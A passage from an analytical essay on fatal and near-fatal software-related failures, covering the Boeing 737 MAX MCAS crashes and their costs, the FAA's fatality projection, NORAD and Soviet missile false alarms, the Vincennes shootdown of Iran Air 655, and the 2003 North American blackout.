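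The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. As with the Therac-20, an older design had protections that the newer one lacked. The version of MCAS that Boeing had built earlier for a military tanker, the KC-46, used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, had less power and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the column. This comparison comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after reading Boeing's internal emails. At first, the MAX version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. In March 2016, during development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

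A repair shop had miscalibrated a replacement sensor on Lion Air's aircraft, and it read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. On the flight before the accident, a different crew had the same problem. After MCAS had pushed the nose down several times, the captain used cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor from the electric trim. He reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, and he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The captain told an engineer about the alerts he had seen, but the aircraft flew again with the faulty sensor.

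The next crew kept reversing MCAS with the trim switches instead. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS for almost two minutes, but the crew had no way of knowing this and retracted them. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew reversed all but the last few movements, which they only partly countered, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff.

In Ethiopia, the reading from one sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the other. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed after the first crash. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact they briefly used the electric trim, which suggests they had reconnected the trim motor. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft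 dived into the ground.

### The hazard class and the four-second pilot

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and assigns every failure a hazard class according to its effect. The class determines how rare the failure has to be. Under DO-178, the industry's standard for airborne software, the class also determines how thoroughly developers must check the code, from Level A (the most thorough) down.

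| Hazard class | Effect of the failure | Usual limit, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

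Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", so it had to show that such a failure would be rare but did not have to add a second sensor. A "catastrophic" rating would probably have ruled out the single sensor, because FAA guidance quoted by the House committee does not allow the failure of one component to cause a catastrophe.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency for which they already had a procedure, and respond within about four seconds. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but the NTSB found that it had never simulated the sensor failure itself, which also set off other warnings. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The Flight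 Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying that pilots facing several alarms at once had not behaved as Boeing and the FAA expected.

By November 2012, Boeing had some evidence against the four-second assumption from two of its test pilots, who had flown a simulated stabilizer failure during a tight turn. One, helped by a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's internal documents then rated the failure in such a turn as hazardous if the crew reacted in the typical time and catastrophic if they were slow. An engineer asked whether the team should choose the higher rating, assuming that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The committee found no sign that anyone gave these results to the FAA. The results show how much the rating depended on a few seconds' difference in reaction time,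 though they don't prove that the major rating was wrong, since it applied to normal flight and not to tight turns.

A separate weakness was that MCAS could activate repeatedly, which effectively removed the limit on how far it could move the stabilizer. Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an article on an aviation blog, asks why Boeing did not treat this as hazardous. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation. This would be roughly true if pilots fully reversed each stabilizer movement before the next. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move.

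The rating depended on pilots, most of whom had never heard of MCAS. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The official who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The MAX's chief engineer told the committee that when he approved MCAS, he hadn't known that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

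### Code that did what Boeing specified

*A small taste of what we're up against* includes a claim, made three days before the Lion Air crash, that no airliner in passenger service had been lost to a software fault. On the day of the crash, the contributor who made that claim wrote that most aviation software incidents came from code that correctly followed unsafe requirements. One of his examples was an Airbus A330 that pitched down in 2008 because an algorithm could not handle spikes in angle-of-attack data.

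MCAS fits his description closely. As designed, it activated above the threshold, stopped when the pilots trimmed and started again after five seconds. Under a strict definition of a software fault, his claim is still true despite the crashes, which killed 346 people. A higher software level would probably not have prevented them, because most of the extra checking is meant to ensure that code meets its requirements. A higher hazard class could have helped by forcing Boeing to use both sensors.

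Two facts give good reason to reject the strict definition. First, the House committee found that Boeing's design requirements prohibited MCAS from putting the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive. The code therefore followed its detailed instructions but violated a more general requirement, so whether it "met its specification" depends on which document counts as the specification. Second, the main repair was a software change. The new version compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose.

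The MAX had another fault that was closer to an ordinary bug. Boeing intended every MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had also chosen an optional indicator. It's hard to know whether the alert would have saved anyone, because the crews already had more warnings than they could easily interpret.

Software was not the sole cause of the crashes under any definition. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) states that Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors. The miscalibrated sensor alone involved a repair shop and the airline's maintenance staff. A list of deaths caused only by software would therefore exclude all 346 deaths in the two crashes.

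### Why the toll stopped at 346

Investigators know of three flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. Two of them crashed, killing everyone on board (189 and 157 people, an average of 173). The breakdown of deaths used earlier therefore gives 3 × 173 × 2/3 × 1, or 346. Like most counts, this excludes an Indonesian diver who died while searching for bodies. There were fewer failures than with the Therac-25, but each one exposed more than a hundred people.

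The death toll was limited by the number of people on each aircraft and by the grounding of the fleet after two crashes. MCAS had a common-mode fault, present in all 387 MAX aircraft that airlines had received by March 2019. The fault was harmless until a sensor failed, and sensors on different aircraft fail at different times. The accidents therefore happened one at a time, which gave regulators a chance to prevent more after the first. A fault triggered by a particular date might have affected hundreds of aircraft on the same day.

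The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash. Nine days later, it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, and it told Boeing to change the software. The order didn't name MCAS. Over the next few months, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the original version of the software. After the Ethiopian crash, other countries grounded the MAX first. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash, when satellite data and wreckage indicated that the two accidents were similar.

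### The deaths the FAA predicted

By the time of the second crash, the FAA had already estimated how many people MCAS would kill if nobody fixed it. Its analysts completed the calculation on 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash. They predicted 15.4 further fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, figures that The Columbian reports. The method amounts to this:

*deaths = sensor failures × share of crews who respond wrongly × people on board × 1.05*

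The last factor allows for five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board. The analysts assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of about 30 years. They also assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to handle the emergency, even with the FAA's new instructions. If one sensor failure in 100 led to a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 sensor failures, or roughly one a week across the fleet. The number of deaths implies about 181 people on board each aircraft.

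The predicted toll was more than eight times the actual one. The fault killed 346 people in less than two years, in a small fleet that regulators then grounded, while the prediction of 2,921 deaths was for a much larger fleet flying with the same fault for three decades. Nobody expected that many deaths, because the FAA thought Boeing would have a repair ready by July 2019. Under the FAA's assumptions, if about 400 aircraft were flying until then, the chance of another crash was only about one in 40. This may explain why officials allowed the aircraft to keep flying despite an estimate of 15 crashes without a repair.

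The weakest assumption was almost certainly the one about crews. The implied rate of sensor failures looks reasonable. By March 2019 the fleet had accumulated very roughly 300 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year), so about three aircraft should have been affected, and two are known to have been. But only the Ethiopian crew faced the emergency after the FAA had issued its instructions, and they did not survive it. If the FAA was right about crews, the chance of this was one in 100. The true share of crews who would fail can't be determined from a single case, but the slow response of Boeing's test pilot and the Lion Air crash also suggest that it was well above 1%.

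The estimated numbers of crashes and deaths are proportional to that share. If one crew in 1,000 failed, the estimate would be 1.5 crashes and about 290 deaths. If one in ten did, it would be 154 crashes and about 29,000 deaths, though airlines would have stopped flying the aircraft long before that many crashes.

The estimated benefit of the grounding is just as uncertain. If the 387 aircraft had kept flying unchanged for the 20 months of the grounding, the expected toll would have been about 0.07 crashes and 13 deaths under the FAA's assumptions, or about four crashes and 700 deaths at the rate up to March 2019 (two crashes in about 300 aircraft-years). Two crashes are too few for a reliable rate, and crews would have been more alert after the second. The higher figure is therefore probably too high, but the lower one seems much less believable.

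Congress ordered an independent review of the FAA's method, and a National Academies panel recommended 13 changes. The panel wanted the FAA to state how uncertain its inputs were, collect data on how crews actually behave and have outsiders check important analyses. It also found that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method and no formal training for others. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that the process "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". For a different analysis, he had asked several pilots how often crews would respond wrongly to a failure, received widely varying answers and settled on one in 100.

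The panel could not say whether the MAX figure arose this way, because the FAA refused to discuss that analysis. The agency told FlightGlobal that such calculations were only one of several tools it used. Boeing said that its analysis had agreed with the FAA's, but this agreement offers little reassurance if both relied on the same assumption about pilots.

### Who paid, and for what

In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion. This consisted of $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and an expected $4 billion for stopping the production line and restarting it slowly. The final cost was probably higher, because the grounding in the United States lasted another ten months. Southwest, the airline with the largest MAX fleet, estimated that the grounding reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million. Boeing's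 compensation covered part of the airlines' losses, so adding those losses to Boeing's total would count that part twice.

The criminal case against Boeing concerned what its employees had told the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and the government agreed to delay prosecution and drop the case after three years if Boeing complied. Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* lists a fine of $243.6 million and $500 million for the victims' families. About $1.77 billion was for airlines. Boeing had already included the airlines' share in its earlier accounting charges, so adding the full settlement to those charges would overstate the loss.

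Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal that December because of its process for choosing an outside monitor. In May 2025, the two sides reached a new agreement under which the government would drop the charge (Richer, 2025, *Boeing strikes $1.1 billion deal with Justice Department*). O'Connor approved the dismissal in November 2025, although he did not believe it served the public interest. He thought he had no authority to refuse (Brooks, 2025, *Boeing's 737 MAX Plea Deal Approved*). Despite the headline, Boeing did not plead guilty. The new fine was $487.2 million, half of which was the 2021 fine that Boeing had already paid.

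| Cost to Boeing | Amount | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines | $8.3 billion | Grounding |
| Higher production costs | $6.3 billion | Grounding |
| Stopping and restarting production | $4 billion (estimate) | Grounding |
| Funds for families, 2021 and 2025 | $0.94 billion | Crashes |
| Criminal fines, 2021 and 2025 | $0.49 billion | Misleading the FAA |
| Spending on compliance and safety, 2025 | About $0.45 billion | Misleading the FAA |

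On these figures, the grounding cost Boeing about 20 times as much as the funds for the families. Those funds come to roughly $2.7 million per person killed. The true ratio is lower because many families also reached private settlements, mostly on undisclosed terms. In November 2025 a jury in Chicago awarded more than $28 million to the family of a woman who died in the Ethiopian crash. If every family had received that much, the total would be about $9.7 billion, or about half of Boeing's estimate for the grounding. The two destroyed aircraft add little, since their list price was about $120 million each.

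The split is less clear than it appears in the table. The grounding would not have happened without the crashes, although a cautious regulator could have imposed one after the first crash, or before either. Fixing the reliance on a single sensor during development would have cost far less than $18.6 billion. Most of the loss arose because Boeing had delivered 387 aircraft and was still building more when there was no approved repair.

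### The Airbus recall of November 2025

A much larger recall by Airbus caused a much smaller loss. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital, but nobody died. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that control pitch, and that a recent software version had left that computer vulnerable.

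On 28 November, Airbus asked airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family jets in service, and European regulators required the work before the aircraft carried passengers again. Most aircraft only needed the previous software version reinstalled, which took a few hours, but some older ones needed new hardware. Airlines delayed and cancelled flights over a busy weekend, but by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

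The Airbus recall affected about 15 times as many aircraft as the MAX grounding, but for a far shorter time. In the United States the MAX grounding lasted 616 days, so 387 aircraft lost a total of about 238,000 days of flying. Even if all 6,000 Airbus jets had stood idle for three days, they would have lost only 18,000. The MAX grounding lasted longer mainly because Boeing had to redesign MCAS, retrain pilots and convince regulators around the world, whereas Airbus could go back to an earlier software version that was already approved.

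The FAA waited for a second crash, while Airbus and its regulators acted after an incident with no deaths. They may have been more cautious, but their decision was also much cheaper. They had another reason to hurry, because a burst of solar radiation could reach many aircraft at about the same time, unlike the separate sensor failures that set off MCAS.

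## Missile-warning false alarms and the shooting down of Iran Air 655

The MAX's pilots had to fight software that was already moving their aircraft, but a nuclear warning system only displays data, and people decide how to respond. Its false alarms are therefore a good test of how far human intermediaries limit deaths. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers reported several nuclear attacks that were not happening, and nobody died. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down Iran Air 655, killing all 290 people on board, even though the ship's computers had recorded correct data about the approaching airliner.

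### From a warning to a launch

NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, ran the American missile-warning system. Satellites detected the infrared light of burning rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. NORAD's computers combined these data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, to a reserve centre and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles, so their duty officers could compare NORAD's results with what the sensors had detected.

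Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, describe three levels of conference call:

1. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts evaluated the data.
2. In a threat assessment conference, more senior officers joined them and took the first steps to protect American forces.
3. A missile attack conference brought in all the senior leaders, including the president.

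In the 18 months to June 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario made NORAD's screens show a mass attack that included more than 200 missiles from submarines. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. A U.S. launch would still have required a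 missile attack conference and a presidential decision.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, without him on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) states that missile crews went on higher alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, so his account is probably the better one.

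Wright also repeats the usual explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

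NORAD was testing software on the computers it used for real warnings. It had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. A separate test centre set up after the alarm cost $16 million.

### Zeroes that became twos

A failed 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check its communication lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeroes for the numbers of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeroes with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the errors they were sending.

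At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles after six minutes, and the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles after twelve. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

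The officers had three reasons to disbelieve the warning. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers. According to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. By then the Pacific Command's airborne command post had taken off, even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. A conference at that level triggered its departure.

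NORAD's programmers added a check to catch the error if it recurred. The error did recur on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause, and the check failed to detect it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, records that this alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

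Software contributed to the failure along with the broken chip. The General Accounting Office report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to procedural errors and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD later added programs that compared each outgoing message with the original data, and it stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. If NORAD had made either change earlier, the broken chip would probably have done no harm.

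The best-known story about these alarms may describe June 1980 rather than November 1979, the date given in Robert Gates's memoir. According to the memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes, a White House aide, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other systems had detected no launches. The evidence for June is that the alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about the same hour and produced similar false counts, and that a later posting by the Archive quotes Odom as saying he listened to that night's conference. Whatever the date, the story suggests that a false count could reach the president's adviser some minutes before the correction did.

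### Five missiles in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Its sensors had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flame of a rocket motor. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in the bunker south of Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts his reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. In *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a reprint of that article, Petrov recalls being in shock for 15 seconds and deciding in under five minutes.

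Many accounts add that ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and RFE/RL lists this among Petrov's reasons, but it was probably weak evidence when he made his decision. The main American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile that flew for about 30. If Soviet radars performed similarly, they could not have detected a real attack in its first five minutes. Petrov had to rely on what he knew about nuclear strategy and about Oko. He knew Oko well because he worked on its software, but he did not entirely trust it. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), it had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

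The sensor had detected real light, but the system misclassified it as a launch. This looks like a fault in the design requirements, which had not allowed for such reflections, although Forden and colleagues also describe hardware that the Soviet Union had rushed into service.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and he could not have kept the alarm secret, since the system had already sent it to the general staff automatically. He told his superiors that it was false. How much his report mattered depends on what they would have done without it. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. But the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, so its leaders had less reason to launch on a satellite warning alone. That is probably the better guide to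 Soviet plans, though frightened leaders might not have followed those plans that night.

### What the Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian military aircraft also used that airport. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar data, displayed each aircraft as a numbered track and guided the ship's missiles. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the crew fired two missiles at it.

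US Navy investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them and had transmitted a military code. The investigators thought an operator had probably left his identification equipment pointed at the airport and picked up a signal from a military aircraft there. Another sailor checked a timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

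The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew sent repeated radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency the airliner could not receive, and its silence made it look more hostile. Someone called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had been following the same aircraft and had decided it was no threat.

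Fogarty's report found that Aegis had worked as designed and attributed the mistakes to the crew, who had distorted the data under stress to fit the attack they expected. The program held the right altitude and transponder code, so under a strict definition there was no software fault, and some lists leave the case out for that reason.

Other lists include the shootdown because of how the system presented the data. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive readings on a small display. The Navy's own review recommended changing this. Later analysts have also pointed out that Aegis changed the airliner's track number, and that the original number went to an American aircraft descending far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the American aircraft's correct altitude instead of the airliner's.

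Iran Air 655 is a software accident under the broad definition used here, because a design that was hard to use correctly contributed to the deaths. The crew's errors were the main cause. The 290 deaths equal about a quarter of MacKenzie's total. The newspaper survey by Ko and colleagues can't have included them, because the largest death toll it found was 270.

### When a person can catch the error

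A human check works only if the person has enough time, a safe way to wait, and the independent information that the staff in Panama lacked.

| Case | Information independent of the error | Time to recognise or decide | Apparent cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Direct data from sensors | 1 to 8 minutes | Moderate: some forces would survive an attack |
| June 1980 | Direct data from sensors, conflicting displays | 2 to 3 minutes | Moderate, and lower once the bomber crews were ready |
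| September 1983 | Petrov's knowledge of strategy and of Oko | Under 5 minutes | Moderate: Soviet forces could retaliate later |
| July 1988 | Recorded altitude and code, the frigate's judgement | Under 4 minutes | Possible loss of the ship |

The captain of the Vincennes had about as much time as Petrov, and the right information was on board his ship, so neither time nor information alone explains the different outcomes. The captain believed he could lose his ship if he waited, and a missile cannot be recalled. SAC, by contrast, could start its bombers' engines on a false alarm and switch them off again, so its officers could act quickly and still take time to check.

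Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, argues that AI in warning systems poses a further problem because people do not normally know how such a system reaches its conclusions and so can't be certain they are correct. The officers in 1980 could look at the sensor data themselves, so they did not need to understand NORAD's computers. If an AI system processed all the sensor data before anyone saw them, officers would lose that check.

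Checking also has drawbacks. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that came after false data, and Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

### How much the harmless alarms prove

There were too few alarms to conclude from the absence of deaths that the danger was small. If each of the four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference had one chance in ten of leading to a launch, which would be a terrible risk, all four would still end harmlessly about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even if we count all 147 conferences about possible threats, and give each one chance in 100, all of them would end harmlessly 23% of the time. People's actions during the alarms are better evidence of the danger than the outcome.

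Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the computers' errors at every step. Brown went further and told Carter there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. The record largely supports the senators. Officers doubted the displays within minutes, the sensor data contradicted what the displays showed, and no alarm was escalated to the conference that would have included the president.

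Wright attributes the safe outcome partly to luck. In 1979 relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, communications worked and the radars were not tracking any unrelated launches. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or political crisis could have led to a more dangerous response. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained in 1979 of "complacency" about false alerts.

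To decide between these views, we would need to know whether the safeguards would have worked in worse conditions. They were less independent than one might expect from their number, because in 1979 and 1980 they all depended largely on the sensors having detected nothing. A real launch could have taken away that reassurance. In March 1980, for example, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared at first to threaten the United States.

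Such a coincidence would be rare if the events were unrelated. NORAD's duty officers dealt with 78 possibly threatening detections in 1979. If each took ten minutes to resolve, they occupied 13 hours of the year, so a computer fault at a random moment would have about a 1 in 670 chance of beginning during one of them. NORAD estimated that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, which gives roughly one coincidence every two or three centuries. But in a crisis both sides move forces and hold exercises, and officers expect an attack, so the risks would rise together.

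There is no record of a false nuclear alarm in the middle of a battle. The closest case is the Vincennes, where the crew made the error although the ship's computer had the correct data. This was only one ship, and its captain could fire without asking a president, but it is a good reason to doubt Brown's "no chance". Even a very small probability of nuclear war matters because so many people could die. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and one in 100,000 serious false alarms led to one, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths per alarm, nearly three times the combined toll of the two MAX crashes.

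## The 2003 blackout and failed emergency calls

On 14 August 2003, high-voltage lines were failing in Ohio, but the screens used by controllers at an electricity company there did not show it. The blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It harmed people by removing a service they needed to stay alive, and failures of emergency telephone numbers do the same on a smaller scale. Deaths of this kind are hard to count. New York City's health department attributed six deaths to the blackout, while a later study of the city's death records estimated about 90.

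### Alarms that stopped without warning

The Ohio power company FirstEnergy monitored its lines with XA/21, a computer system made by GE. Its controllers couldn't watch thousands of readings at once, so they relied on alarms to tell them when a line had switched off. The alarms stopped at 14:14, and it took about eight weeks to find out why. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the fault as a race condition, the same type of error as the editing fault in the Therac-25. A coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an infinite loop.

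The two processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds. Engineers had to add delays to slow the program down while feeding it alarms to reproduce the failure. A GE manager said that XA/21 systems had run for more than three million hours, or about 340 years, without triggering the bug. He doubted that more testing would have found it.

The official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), traces how the failure spread through FirstEnergy's computers:

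1. New readings piled up behind the stalled alarm program and overflowed its buffers.
2. At 14:41 the server running the alarms failed. The system moved all of its programs to a backup server, including the alarm program, which was still stalled.
3. The backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds.
4. At 15:08 technicians finished restarting the first server. Its diagnostics showed that every program was running, but the alarms were still frozen.

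The backup gave no protection because it inherited the same program in the same state.

The controllers didn't know that they had lost their alarms, because a stalled alarm system looks the same as one with no alarms to show. FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to warn them of this failure, although the alarms had failed before in other ways. The failing servers automatically paged the technicians, who did not tell the control room, and the controllers did not tell the technicians that anything was wrong until 15:42. The rest of the system was still collecting correct data, so the controllers could have found the failed lines by searching individual screens, but they had no reason to do so.

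Other people gave FirstEnergy's controllers reasons to doubt their computer. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, telephoned about a line that had switched off and on again. FirstEnergy had no alarm for the event, and when AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm it, the controller still saw no problem. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings, and the last time he warned, "We ain't going to be here much longer". Unlike the staff in Panama, the controllers had plenty of independent evidence, but until about 15:45 they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

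### Three trees and a fourth line

When a transmission line fails, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. The extra current heats them, so they expand and sag. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and three lines sagged into them and failed while carrying loads within their limits.

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Reason it switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
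| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star | Over 120% | A protective relay mistook the overload for a short circuit |

After the third failure, power shifted onto smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland, which also sagged and failed. The loss of the Sammis–Star line then started a cascade that nobody could have stopped by hand. About six minutes later, the north-eastern grid had split into separate pieces and much of it had no power.

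A regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, was supposed to notice dangers that a single utility had missed, but it had a separate software problem that afternoon. The program it used to calculate the state of the grid lacked data on a failed line elsewhere in Ohio and did not produce reliable results. The coordinator could not fully identify FirstEnergy's condition until 16:04, two minutes before the fourth line failed.

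The blackout affected eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the total cost in the United States, which includes more than direct financial loss, range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The task force gives no comparable total for Canada, but it reports that the country lost a net 18.9 million working hours and that Ontario's manufacturing shipments fell by 2.3 billion Canadian dollars.

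### How much blame the software deserves

The task force did not assign software a percentage of the blame. It listed four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how weak the local grid was.
- FirstEnergy did not recognise that its system was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy had not controlled the trees.
- The regional coordinators did not give effective support.

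The alarm failure belongs to the second group, but even there the task force criticised FirstEnergy's practices, not the bug. The company had no procedure to tell controllers whether their tools were working, no effective way to test those tools after a repair, and no backup for monitoring the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry's own standards body, went further in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It denied that events such as "the alarm processor failed" were causes at all, and blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. The Register, however, counted the alarm failure among the direct causes.

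If the alarms had worked, the controllers would have had an hour to act between the first line's failure and the fourth's. Their best option would have been to cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. The investigators modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 and concluded that cutting demand at that stage would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Just before the line failed, the cut would have had to be 1,500 megawatts, only about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the area that went dark.

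FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting off customers and could disconnect only a few of them remotely. Its controllers had no simulator training or formal preparation for such an emergency. With working alarms, they would therefore have had a reasonable chance of preventing the blackout, but might still have failed. Trimming the trees would probably have prevented it even without working alarms. The blackout is a software accident under the broad definition used here, but software was not its main cause.

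### Six deaths or ninety

Most of the six deaths that New York City attributed to the blackout were from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage*. Carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator is easier to link to a blackout than a heart attack on a dark staircase. Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012), a statistician's blog post, points out that the official count includes only deaths that somebody identified as related to the event.

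Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, avoided having to identify individual victims. They estimated excess deaths, using the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005. Their model works roughly like this:

*deaths expected on a day = usual deaths for that weekday, season and weather × (1 + increase on blackout days)*

The model also allows for long-term trends and random daily variation. The last term is zero on every day except 14 and 15 August 2003. The size of the increase that best fits the data gives the effect of the blackout.

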